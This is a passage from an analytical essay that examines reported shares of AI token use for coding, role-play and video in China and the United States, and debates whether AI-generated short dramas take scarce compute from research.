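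OpenRouter's data don't include people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps, businesses that buy directly from a model's developer, or organisations that run models on their own machines. Its customers are disproportionately developers, who presumably write more code than most people, and more than half of the platform's use in 2025 came from outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of how people use their products, but these don't represent a whole country either.

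To find out what people use the models for, OpenRouter takes a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and answers from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. Google software then classifies each prompt by subject, using at most its first 1,000 characters. Programming requests often contain over 20,000 tokens, so this covers little more than 1% of such a request. That may be enough to recognise programming, but it will rarely show whether the program is for a physics experiment or an online shop.

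### Coding and role-play on OpenRouter

According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November. A Global Times editorial gives nearly the same figures for 2026, about 10% in February and around 50% in September. The editorial probably gave the 2025 figures the wrong year, since otherwise programming would have had to fall to a fifth of its earlier share over the winter and then recover. DoNews dates the same rise to 2025. The 11% is a little uncertain because the study's subject data begin only in May 2025.

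The larger change in 2026 was the spread of agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. OpenRouter estimates that agents accounted for 19% of its tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. That November, they made only 21% of requests but accounted for 54% of spending. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, nearly all of them input.

These numbers undermine a common defence of the Chinese figures. DoNews says that a team of eight to ten developers uses 3 to 5 million tokens in a week of intensive work, compared with 80 to 120 million for a ten-minute AI drama. TMTPost concludes that a week of coding uses fewer tokens than a day of making dramas. But 5 million tokens is only 58 average agent requests. At the median gap of 8.5 seconds between requests, a single agent would use that many tokens in about eight minutes and pass the drama's total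 in about three hours. The DoNews figure may be right for developers who occasionally ask a chatbot for help, but it is far too low for teams that work with agents.

Entertainment also takes up a large part of OpenRouter's traffic, as text rather than video. In role-play, a user and a model act out a story or game. In the 2025 study, this made up about 52% of the tokens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across all models, role-play used nearly as many tokens as programming. Almost 60% of role-play fell under role-playing games and about 15% under adult content. Models from outside China handled most role-play. In the study's latest weeks, open-weight models from outside China handled 43% of it, and closed models, most of them American, handled 42%.

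### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in the year to November 2025. Global Times puts the share of Chinese models at roughly two thirds in October 2026, but the weekly share depends on which tokens are counted. For 5 to 11 October, Jiemian News reported 172 trillion tokens in total, with 86.7 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. The other 66 trillion went to models outside the ranking Jiemian used. The Chinese share is 50% if those tokens are included and 82% if they are not.

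Later figures also support a share of at least half. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models among the top nine handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In early December, seven of the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were Chinese.

Chinese models probably have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Open-weight models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones, handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

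### Comparing like with like

ChineseAll's total includes video, while the OpenRouter study covers only language models. Without the 55% for video, software development's 15% is a third of ChineseAll's remaining tokens. Much of the 24% for e-commerce and marketing may also be images and video, and excluding that category too would raise software development's share to 71%. If video also took 55% of American tokens, 58% of text tokens would be 26% of the total. None of these results is an estimate for either country, because the starting figures are unreliable, but including or excluding video is enough to create or reverse the contrast.

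The categories also differ, because the 15% covers only software development. In the OpenRouter study, programming made up 29% of the use of OpenAI's models, slightly less than software's one-third share in China once video is excluded.

The 58% also describes models from one American company rather than people in the United States. A fairer comparison would use Chinese models on the same service, as the study does for 2025:

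| Models on OpenRouter | Reported use, by share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% programming and technology |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | 29% programming, 29% technology |
| Google, late 2025 | about 18% programming |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 40–60% programming |
| DeepSeek | often over two thirds role-play, casual chat and entertainment |
| All Chinese open-weight models | 39% programming and technology, about 33% role-play |

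The differences between companies within each country are as large as the difference between the countries. Qwen's customers used it for programming more than OpenAI's did, and DeepSeek's customers used it mostly for entertainment. The table is weak evidence of what Chinese people do with AI, since people in any country can use these models.

Cross-border use also distorts the national figures. The DoNews columnist says, from personal knowledge rather than a survey, that many programmers at large Chinese companies write code with Claude. She Zongming, a researcher at a digital-economy think tank, told Chao News that such use may not show up in China's token bills. If programmers in China used as many tokens on foreign models as are in the 15% that ChineseAll attributes to software development, that share would rise to 26% of the larger total.

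Chinese video models also have many foreign customers. According to NoNoise, Kuaishou's Kling earns about 70% of its revenue abroad, and MiniMax earns over 60%. If ChineseAll's data include calls from those customers, part of the 55% is video made for people outside China.

OpenRouter's data can't show how large these flows are. Simplified Chinese made up about 5% of tokens in the 2025 study and English 83%, but a Chinese programmer's request may be mostly code and English instructions. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%, but the study doesn't separate China from the rest of Asia.

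Finally, percentages don't show how large the totals are. DoNews points out that even 15% of China's tokens is a large amount. At March's rate, that share would be 21 trillion a day, more than half of the roughly 36 trillion a day that OpenRouter handled for all purposes in late November. NoNoise looked for a count that classifies both countries' tokens by use under the same rules and found none.

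### What difference remains

TMTPost considers both percentages unreliable but thinks they point to a real difference, with Chinese AI used heavily for content and American AI for code. The evidence for this is revenue and customer numbers rather than token counts.

Coding tools have become a large business in the United States. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had 50 million users by July 2026, though Microsoft had earlier counted only about 4.7 million paying subscribers. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, went from about $100 million in annualised revenue at the start of 2025 to over $4 billion in June 2026. The June figure is an estimate from unnamed people quoted in the press. If it is right, Cursor earns more than twice as much as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, based on 未尽研究's annualised figures for the two companies.

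American companies also seem more willing to pay for AI. NoNoise reports that business customers bring in 40% of OpenAI's revenue and 80% of Anthropic's. An entrepreneur who sells AI to companies in both countries told NoNoise that the American ones pay more readily. That is one person's experience, but it fits the revenue figures.

Chinese business use is growing quickly from a smaller base. Zhipu's revenue from its model platform and API reached 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about 28 times as much as a year earlier. MiniMax's sales to businesses grew eightfold to $73.9 million, or 63% of its revenue. TMTPost also cites an Economic Daily figure that 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies use large models and agents, but gives no American figure to compare it with. The 47.5% could presumably include companies that have only run a small trial.

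One platform that sells tokens in China told Chao News that its main customers are exporters, who use AI for product descriptions and websites, and makers of AI short dramas. It said technology companies tend to run small tests before they commit. A single platform can't represent the country, but this mix of customers is what one would expect if content businesses were easier to sell to.

The two countries' leading companies differ most in their choices about video. OpenAI closed Sora and moved resources to coding and business services. NoNoise attributes the closure to cost rather than quality, because video was expensive to run while Claude's coding was driving up Anthropic's revenue. ChineseAll told investors that Sora lacked a commercial use. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has an obvious reason to cut an expensive product that no industry pays for when programmers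 will pay to use the same chips. But both are outsiders' interpretations of OpenAI's decision.

Chinese drama studios and online sellers were already producing huge amounts of video and wanted to make it more cheaply, so video models had ready customers. Kuaishou reported that spending on AI-generated marketing videos on its platform was more than 70% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier.

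American companies still sell AI video generation after the end of Sora. The video company Runway doubled its annualised revenue in five months, reaching $200 million in September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that NoNoise cites. That is about a twentieth of Cursor's revenue. Runway's customers include the fashion house Dolce & Gabbana, which uses it for advertising. Short dramas are also in demand outside China, where ByteDance's app PineDrama passed 100 million downloads in less than a year. With Sora gone and most of Kling's revenue coming from abroad, Chinese models may now be generating some of the video that American companies would otherwise have supplied.

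## Whether short dramas take compute from research

Short dramas take compute from research only if the chips, electricity or public money behind them would otherwise have gone to research. The 55% figure is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show whether a laboratory was waiting for the chips that dramas used. Dramas and research probably compete for some chips inside companies such as ByteDance, which use the same stock to train models and sell video. Dramas probably do little to slow the training of China's most advanced models, which relies largely on better chips outside the country. Drama makers' demand may raise the price that universities and small laboratories pay for chip time, so the effect on them is harder to judge.

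### Gunpowder and firecrackers

In October, many people compared AI to gunpowder, which the West had supposedly made into weapons and China into fireworks. Qian traces the comparison to the writer Lu Xun, who wrote in a 1933 essay on the benefits and harms of electricity that foreigners made gunpowder into bullets to fight their enemies, while China made it into firecrackers to worship the gods. China had invented gunpowder, but at the time it was facing foreign aggression with weaker technology.

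Lu Xun was complaining about priorities, and did not suggest that firecrackers had used up the gunpowder. The October version adds the claim that chips used for short dramas are unavailable for science.

In an essay for Beijing News, which DoNews reprinted in full, She Zongming argues against the comparison but describes the fear behind it sympathetically. According to the essay, Chinese people have worried for years about technologies that other countries can withhold, such as operating systems, chips and the lithography machines that make chips. They expected AI to be used for work on genomes, fluid dynamics and nuclear reactors, then read that its largest use was stories about domineering bosses. Because high-end chips are scarce, they fear that a business with quick returns will take them from slower, more important work. Some would let AI dramas continue but want the government to set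 priorities for compute.

The small audiences strengthen their case. She Zongming reports that the average completion rate of AI dramas fell from 45–60% in 2025 to under 15% in 2026, and most of them probably lose money. The market is slow to correct this. Yuzu Xu points out that when nobody watches a title, the studio has already paid for its tokens. The studio takes the loss only after the compute has been used, and the company that sold the tokens has no financial reason to refuse the next order.

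### The newspapers' replies

Several replies came from state-affiliated newspapers, which have an interest in defending the direction of Chinese AI. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued in a commentary on 21 October that token use, like a record of consumer sales, reflects the market but leaves out much of what a country invests in AI. It listed state research projects, including a shared computing pool of about 100,000 chips and a scientific model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A government plan of August 2025 also put science first among its AI priorities.

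If the state reserves enough chips for research, dramas can grow without harming research. People's Daily does not say how much of the pool's time goes to research or how long researchers wait to use it, and it concedes that China is still struggling with high-end chips. Southern Daily made a narrower point in the headline of an opinion column, which Qian translates as "Don't Judge AI by Its Tokens".

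A Global Times editorial argues that large numbers of paying users spread the cost of running models, so prices fall and more small businesses can afford them. It says that studios that use a model thousands of times also find its faults, such as characters who look different from one shot to the next, which gives developers a reason to fix them. It adds that the scale of use helps fund research. The editorial appeared in a series meant to correct Western reporting on China's economy, although the claim about short dramas' share of compute had spread through Chinese media.

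She Zongming also says that commercial income funds research, and gives two historical examples. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines before they drove factories, and computer games supported Nvidia long before AI did. The Nvidia example is a good one because researchers could use much the same chips that gamers had paid for. But it is a success chosen in hindsight, and a video model is more specialised than a graphics chip. She Zongming, a self-described market fundamentalist, rejects central planning of compute and advises critics to watch fewer dramas and pay for more software.

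Du Hengfeng, a commentator for National Business Daily, thinks whether companies use their chips matters more than what they use them for, because chips are expensive and a company can invest again only if customers provide steady income. That is reasonable, but Du also infers from the 55% figure that video keeps chips close to fully loaded. The figure is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show how much of the time chips sit idle.

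Du also cites OpenAI as a company that works on drug research and video at once, but by then OpenAI had already given up Sora in favour of coding and business services. This supports part of the worry, since OpenAI apparently decided that video was competing with more valuable work. The change mostly benefited other commercial work, though, rather than science.

### What the chips would otherwise do

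APPSO argues that the amount of compute used depends on how much people request. Without dramas, the chips that generate their clips might do another job or stand idle. When studios, advertisers and viewers pay to use chips that would otherwise be idle, research loses nothing. APPSO thinks a problem arises if scarce chips, electricity and public subsidies keep going to dramas and crowd out other uses.

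Export controls weaken APPSO's argument that drama orders will lead cloud companies to add capacity, because the companies can do so only if they can get the chips. If China can get only a fixed number of a certain chip this year, those that cloud companies install for dramas won't be available to laboratories.

ByteDance's figure of 10% for video gives a rough idea of how much compute one company could free for other work. If ByteDance stopped all its video work and divided the chips among its other activities in proportion to their current use, each would have about 11% more. Research would get some of this, but so would the Doubao chatbot and any other service that shares the chips. ByteDance might instead favour whichever activity earned the most, which is unlikely to be fundamental research.

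Training a video model competes with other research more directly than generating clips does, because training needs many powerful chips working together for weeks. ByteDance could have used the 665,000 H100 hours behind Seaweed-7B to train a language model or a model for biology. But developing a video model is also research, and the prospect of sales to drama studios may have influenced ByteDance's choice of which research to do.

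### Scarce chips and idle chips

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's chip shortage as of July, when three of its authors attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Developers there told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100. Chinese companies therefore still train their most advanced models largely on Blackwell-class hardware, a newer Nvidia generation than the H100, through partners outside China. These developers have a reason to stress the shortage, because they want the United States to relax its export controls. Graylin, whose own view is more measured, writes that Chinese laboratories still want better chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage, which has taken considerable engineering time.

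If the most advanced training happens abroad, generating dramas on chips inside China doesn't directly displace it. But domestic chips can still be used for training despite the export controls. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 of its chips into one system, which Graylin considers an expensive but workable way to train models. He thinks it does much less to reduce the cost of each token a finished model produces. Drama studios, which buy huge numbers of tokens, may therefore get better prices from services that run on Nvidia chips, and researchers want those chips too.

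China also seems to have many idle chips. APPSO cites Reuters' finding of 20% to 30% utilisation at some computing centres as a sign of idle machines, but gives no date for the figure. If Reuters measured the share of time that chips spent on jobs, they were idle most of the time, but a busy centre could also have 20% to 30% utilisation if the measure compared the work done with the chips' theoretical maximum.

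Chao News has a newer figure from the National Supercomputing Center in Chengdu, a research centre with more than 2,100 users, which reported utilisation above 78.4% as of the end of September. This probably measures the share of time the machines were in use, since few scientific programs run near a supercomputer's top speed. The figure does not contradict Reuters, because the two reports concern different centres and probably different machines.

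Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center, a government research body, distinguishes ordinary computing, AI computing and supercomputing. Supercomputers do the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while AI models can use less precise arithmetic on chips designed for it. A drama studio would have little use for a machine built for simulations, so if scientists have to wait for supercomputer time in Chengdu, AI dramas are unlikely to be the reason.

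Idle AI chips in small centres are a poor substitute for a frontier training cluster. One public centre in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, has 400P of computing capacity in service. If P means a thousand trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI, that roughly equals 400 H100 chips at full speed. Even 400 H100s would need 69 days to train Seaweed-7B, and frontier models are far larger. Several small centres can't easily train a model together, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a cluster.

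Such centres can still support smaller research projects. A local AI institute rents six of the Taizhou centre's servers to develop software for mould design and factory inspection. Video generation can also run on modest chips such as Nvidia's L20. Dramas are therefore more likely to compete with a university group that needs a few servers than with a company training a frontier model. If the servers would otherwise be idle, there is enough capacity for both dramas and small research projects.

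### Prices, queues and electricity

Demand from drama studios can affect researchers indirectly by raising the price of chip time. After April's price rises of up to 34%, a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy up to 25% fewer GPU-hours. CAICT also reported that the price of tokens had doubled. But AI agents were adding to demand too, so the whole increase can't be attributed to studios.

The long queues for Seedance 2.0 suggest that suitable chips were scarce, even if other chips were idle. They also mean that ByteDance did not move enough chips from its other work to meet the drama studios' demand, so the studios were short of compute at that point.

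High demand is drawing in new suppliers. Yuzu Xu reports that Jingang Photovoltaic, a loss-making solar company in Gansu, signed a contract to sell an unnamed customer up to 1.5 billion yuan of compute. That is five times its previous year's revenue, although only the first 384 million yuan has a firm price. In October, Jingang agreed to buy 480 million yuan of chips and servers but warned that foreign technology controls could disrupt the supply, so money alone may not be enough to expand capacity.

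Electricity is a weaker reason for concern nationally, though a large data centre can strain a local grid. Qian's generous estimate for dramas was 2,500 trillion tokens in eight months. The most demanding video model that Chung and colleagues tested used 10 joules per token. At that rate, the chips would use about 7 terawatt-hours, or about 0.1% of China's electricity use over those months, given that the country uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year. Cooling and other equipment would add to this.

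### Token factories and public money

The operators of Zhengzhou's "token factory" designed it to handle many requests from drama makers at once with little delay. APPSO sees the factory as evidence that dramas create new capacity. Whether the factory added capacity depends on where its chips came from. If the operators bought chips that would otherwise have gone to a university, the factory only moved capacity from one use to another.

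APPSO doesn't say who paid for the factory or whether its customers get a subsidy. If studios pay the full cost, the city gives up little. If the city pays part of it, the effect on research depends on what the city would otherwise have spent the money on, such as a laboratory or a road.

Local officials have reasons to support dramas. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Local governments offer AI companies help such as office space and limited compute. A drama industry can produce jobs and taxes within a year or two, whereas fundamental research may take decades and benefit another province.

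Xi'an is an example of the attraction. Local media there put the city's yearly short-drama output at over 6 billion yuan, including about 3.5 billion in growth from AI dramas. These figures describe the industry's size and are not evidence that Xi'an subsidises compute for dramas or has its own token factory.

### Whether drama income reaches research

The argument that dramas help finance AI companies has some basis, because video is one of the few AI products that people in China readily pay for. Graylin found that text models and general assistants earn little there, while consumers and businesses pay for video generation. Yuzu Xu puts video at 32.7% of China's market for model APIs in the first half of 2026.

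But ByteDance's research doesn't depend on this income. 未尽研究 put the annualised revenue of ByteDance's whole model business at about $4 billion, or 29 billion yuan. That is about a seventh of the company's planned capital spending of 200 billion yuan, and it also has to cover the cost of serving customers. Most of the money for new chips must come from elsewhere, such as advertising.

Dramas contribute to that business too. About 70% of short dramas' turnover goes to advertising. At that share, advertising for AI dramas would come to 28 billion yuan in 2026 if DataEye's forecast is right. Some of it presumably goes to Douyin and ByteDance's other apps, so ByteDance could earn more from advertising these dramas than from the tokens used to make them. But without AI, studios would probably have spent part of this money advertising live-action dramas.

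At smaller companies, investors pay for much of the research. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Even after rapid growth, its total revenue from text and video was only about $117 million in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's research is even more clearly independent of sales, as Graylin describes the company as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Video income may help a company attract investors, but that is a weaker claim than saying that drama viewers fund research.

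Which research the money supports also matters. APPSO expects drama orders to push developers towards consistent characters, more stimulating shots and bulk production. People's Daily and She Zongming both point to industrial uses of video models, including factory training and simulations for self-driving cars. Some of the improvements should carry over to those uses, but keeping characters consistent is less obviously useful for research in fields such as chemistry.

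Some methods that lower the cost of running models could help all kinds of AI. The Global Times credits China's strength in low-cost models largely to the demands of serving AI at scale. Graylin's account suggests another cause: companies that can't buy enough good chips have to use fewer of them. Both causes probably contributed, and the chip shortage would have existed without short dramas.

### Pleasure as a reason

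Critics and defenders of AI dramas mostly agree that compute should serve a useful purpose, but disagree about whether dramas do. Qian rejects this standard, arguing that Chinese society judges people and technologies so much by their productivity that even resting can feel like a personal failing. In Qian's view, short dramas offer an escape from that pressure, and the shame people feel about watching them comes from the same pressure. Qian accepts criticism of shoddy production, but thinks enjoyment should not need a productive purpose to justify it.

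Xu Xiaoke comes close to this view in Guangming Daily. Xu writes that not all popular creative work needs a serious educational or scientific purpose, and that AI lets ordinary people make things that once required professional equipment. Xu also wants compute to go to research and treats the two aims as compatible.

Qian's argument is a good answer to people who regard any use of AI for entertainment as a waste. It does not settle how to divide scarce chips, since enjoyment can be worthwhile and still be worth less than a new drug. It is also a weak defence of the many dramas that hardly anyone watches, because they use chips but give very little enjoyment.

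### What the regulator has done

The broadcasting regulator has begun to favour live-action dramas over AI ones. At an industry conference on 5 November, one of its officials summarised the policy as "support live-action dramas and regulate AI ones", in Yuzu Xu's translation. Live-action productions are to get help with funding, awards and recommendation algorithms. The regulator wants to hold the number of AI dramas steady and raise their quality.

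Platforms had removed 68,000 short dramas by mid-September, equal to 16% of all titles released from January to August. More than 90% of the removals involved AI. Xu Xiaoke describes the campaign as a response to vulgar or harmful content and copyright infringement. Makers of AI dramas have had to label them since 1 September, and in November the official told platforms to have a person review every title before release.

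None of these measures limits how many tokens a studio can buy or reserves chips for research. By the time a platform reviews or removes a drama, the studio has already used the compute to generate it. Reviewing every drama may not slow production much either. At about 1,800 new titles a day and 100 minutes each, platforms would have to watch 3,000 hours of footage a day, which would take about 375 people working eight-hour days.

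A real limit on the number of AI dramas would reduce demand for compute. Yuzu Xu expects it would hurt the companies selling video models well before viewers noticed. Support for live-action work could have a similar effect if studios went back to filming actors.

The push for quality could instead increase token use. A studio that moves from 720p to 1080p uses 2.25 times as many tokens for the same footage. If it also generates each shot ten times instead of five, it uses 4.5 times as many. The industry would then have to release 78% fewer minutes of drama to keep its token use the same, but the regulator has asked only for the number of titles to hold steady.
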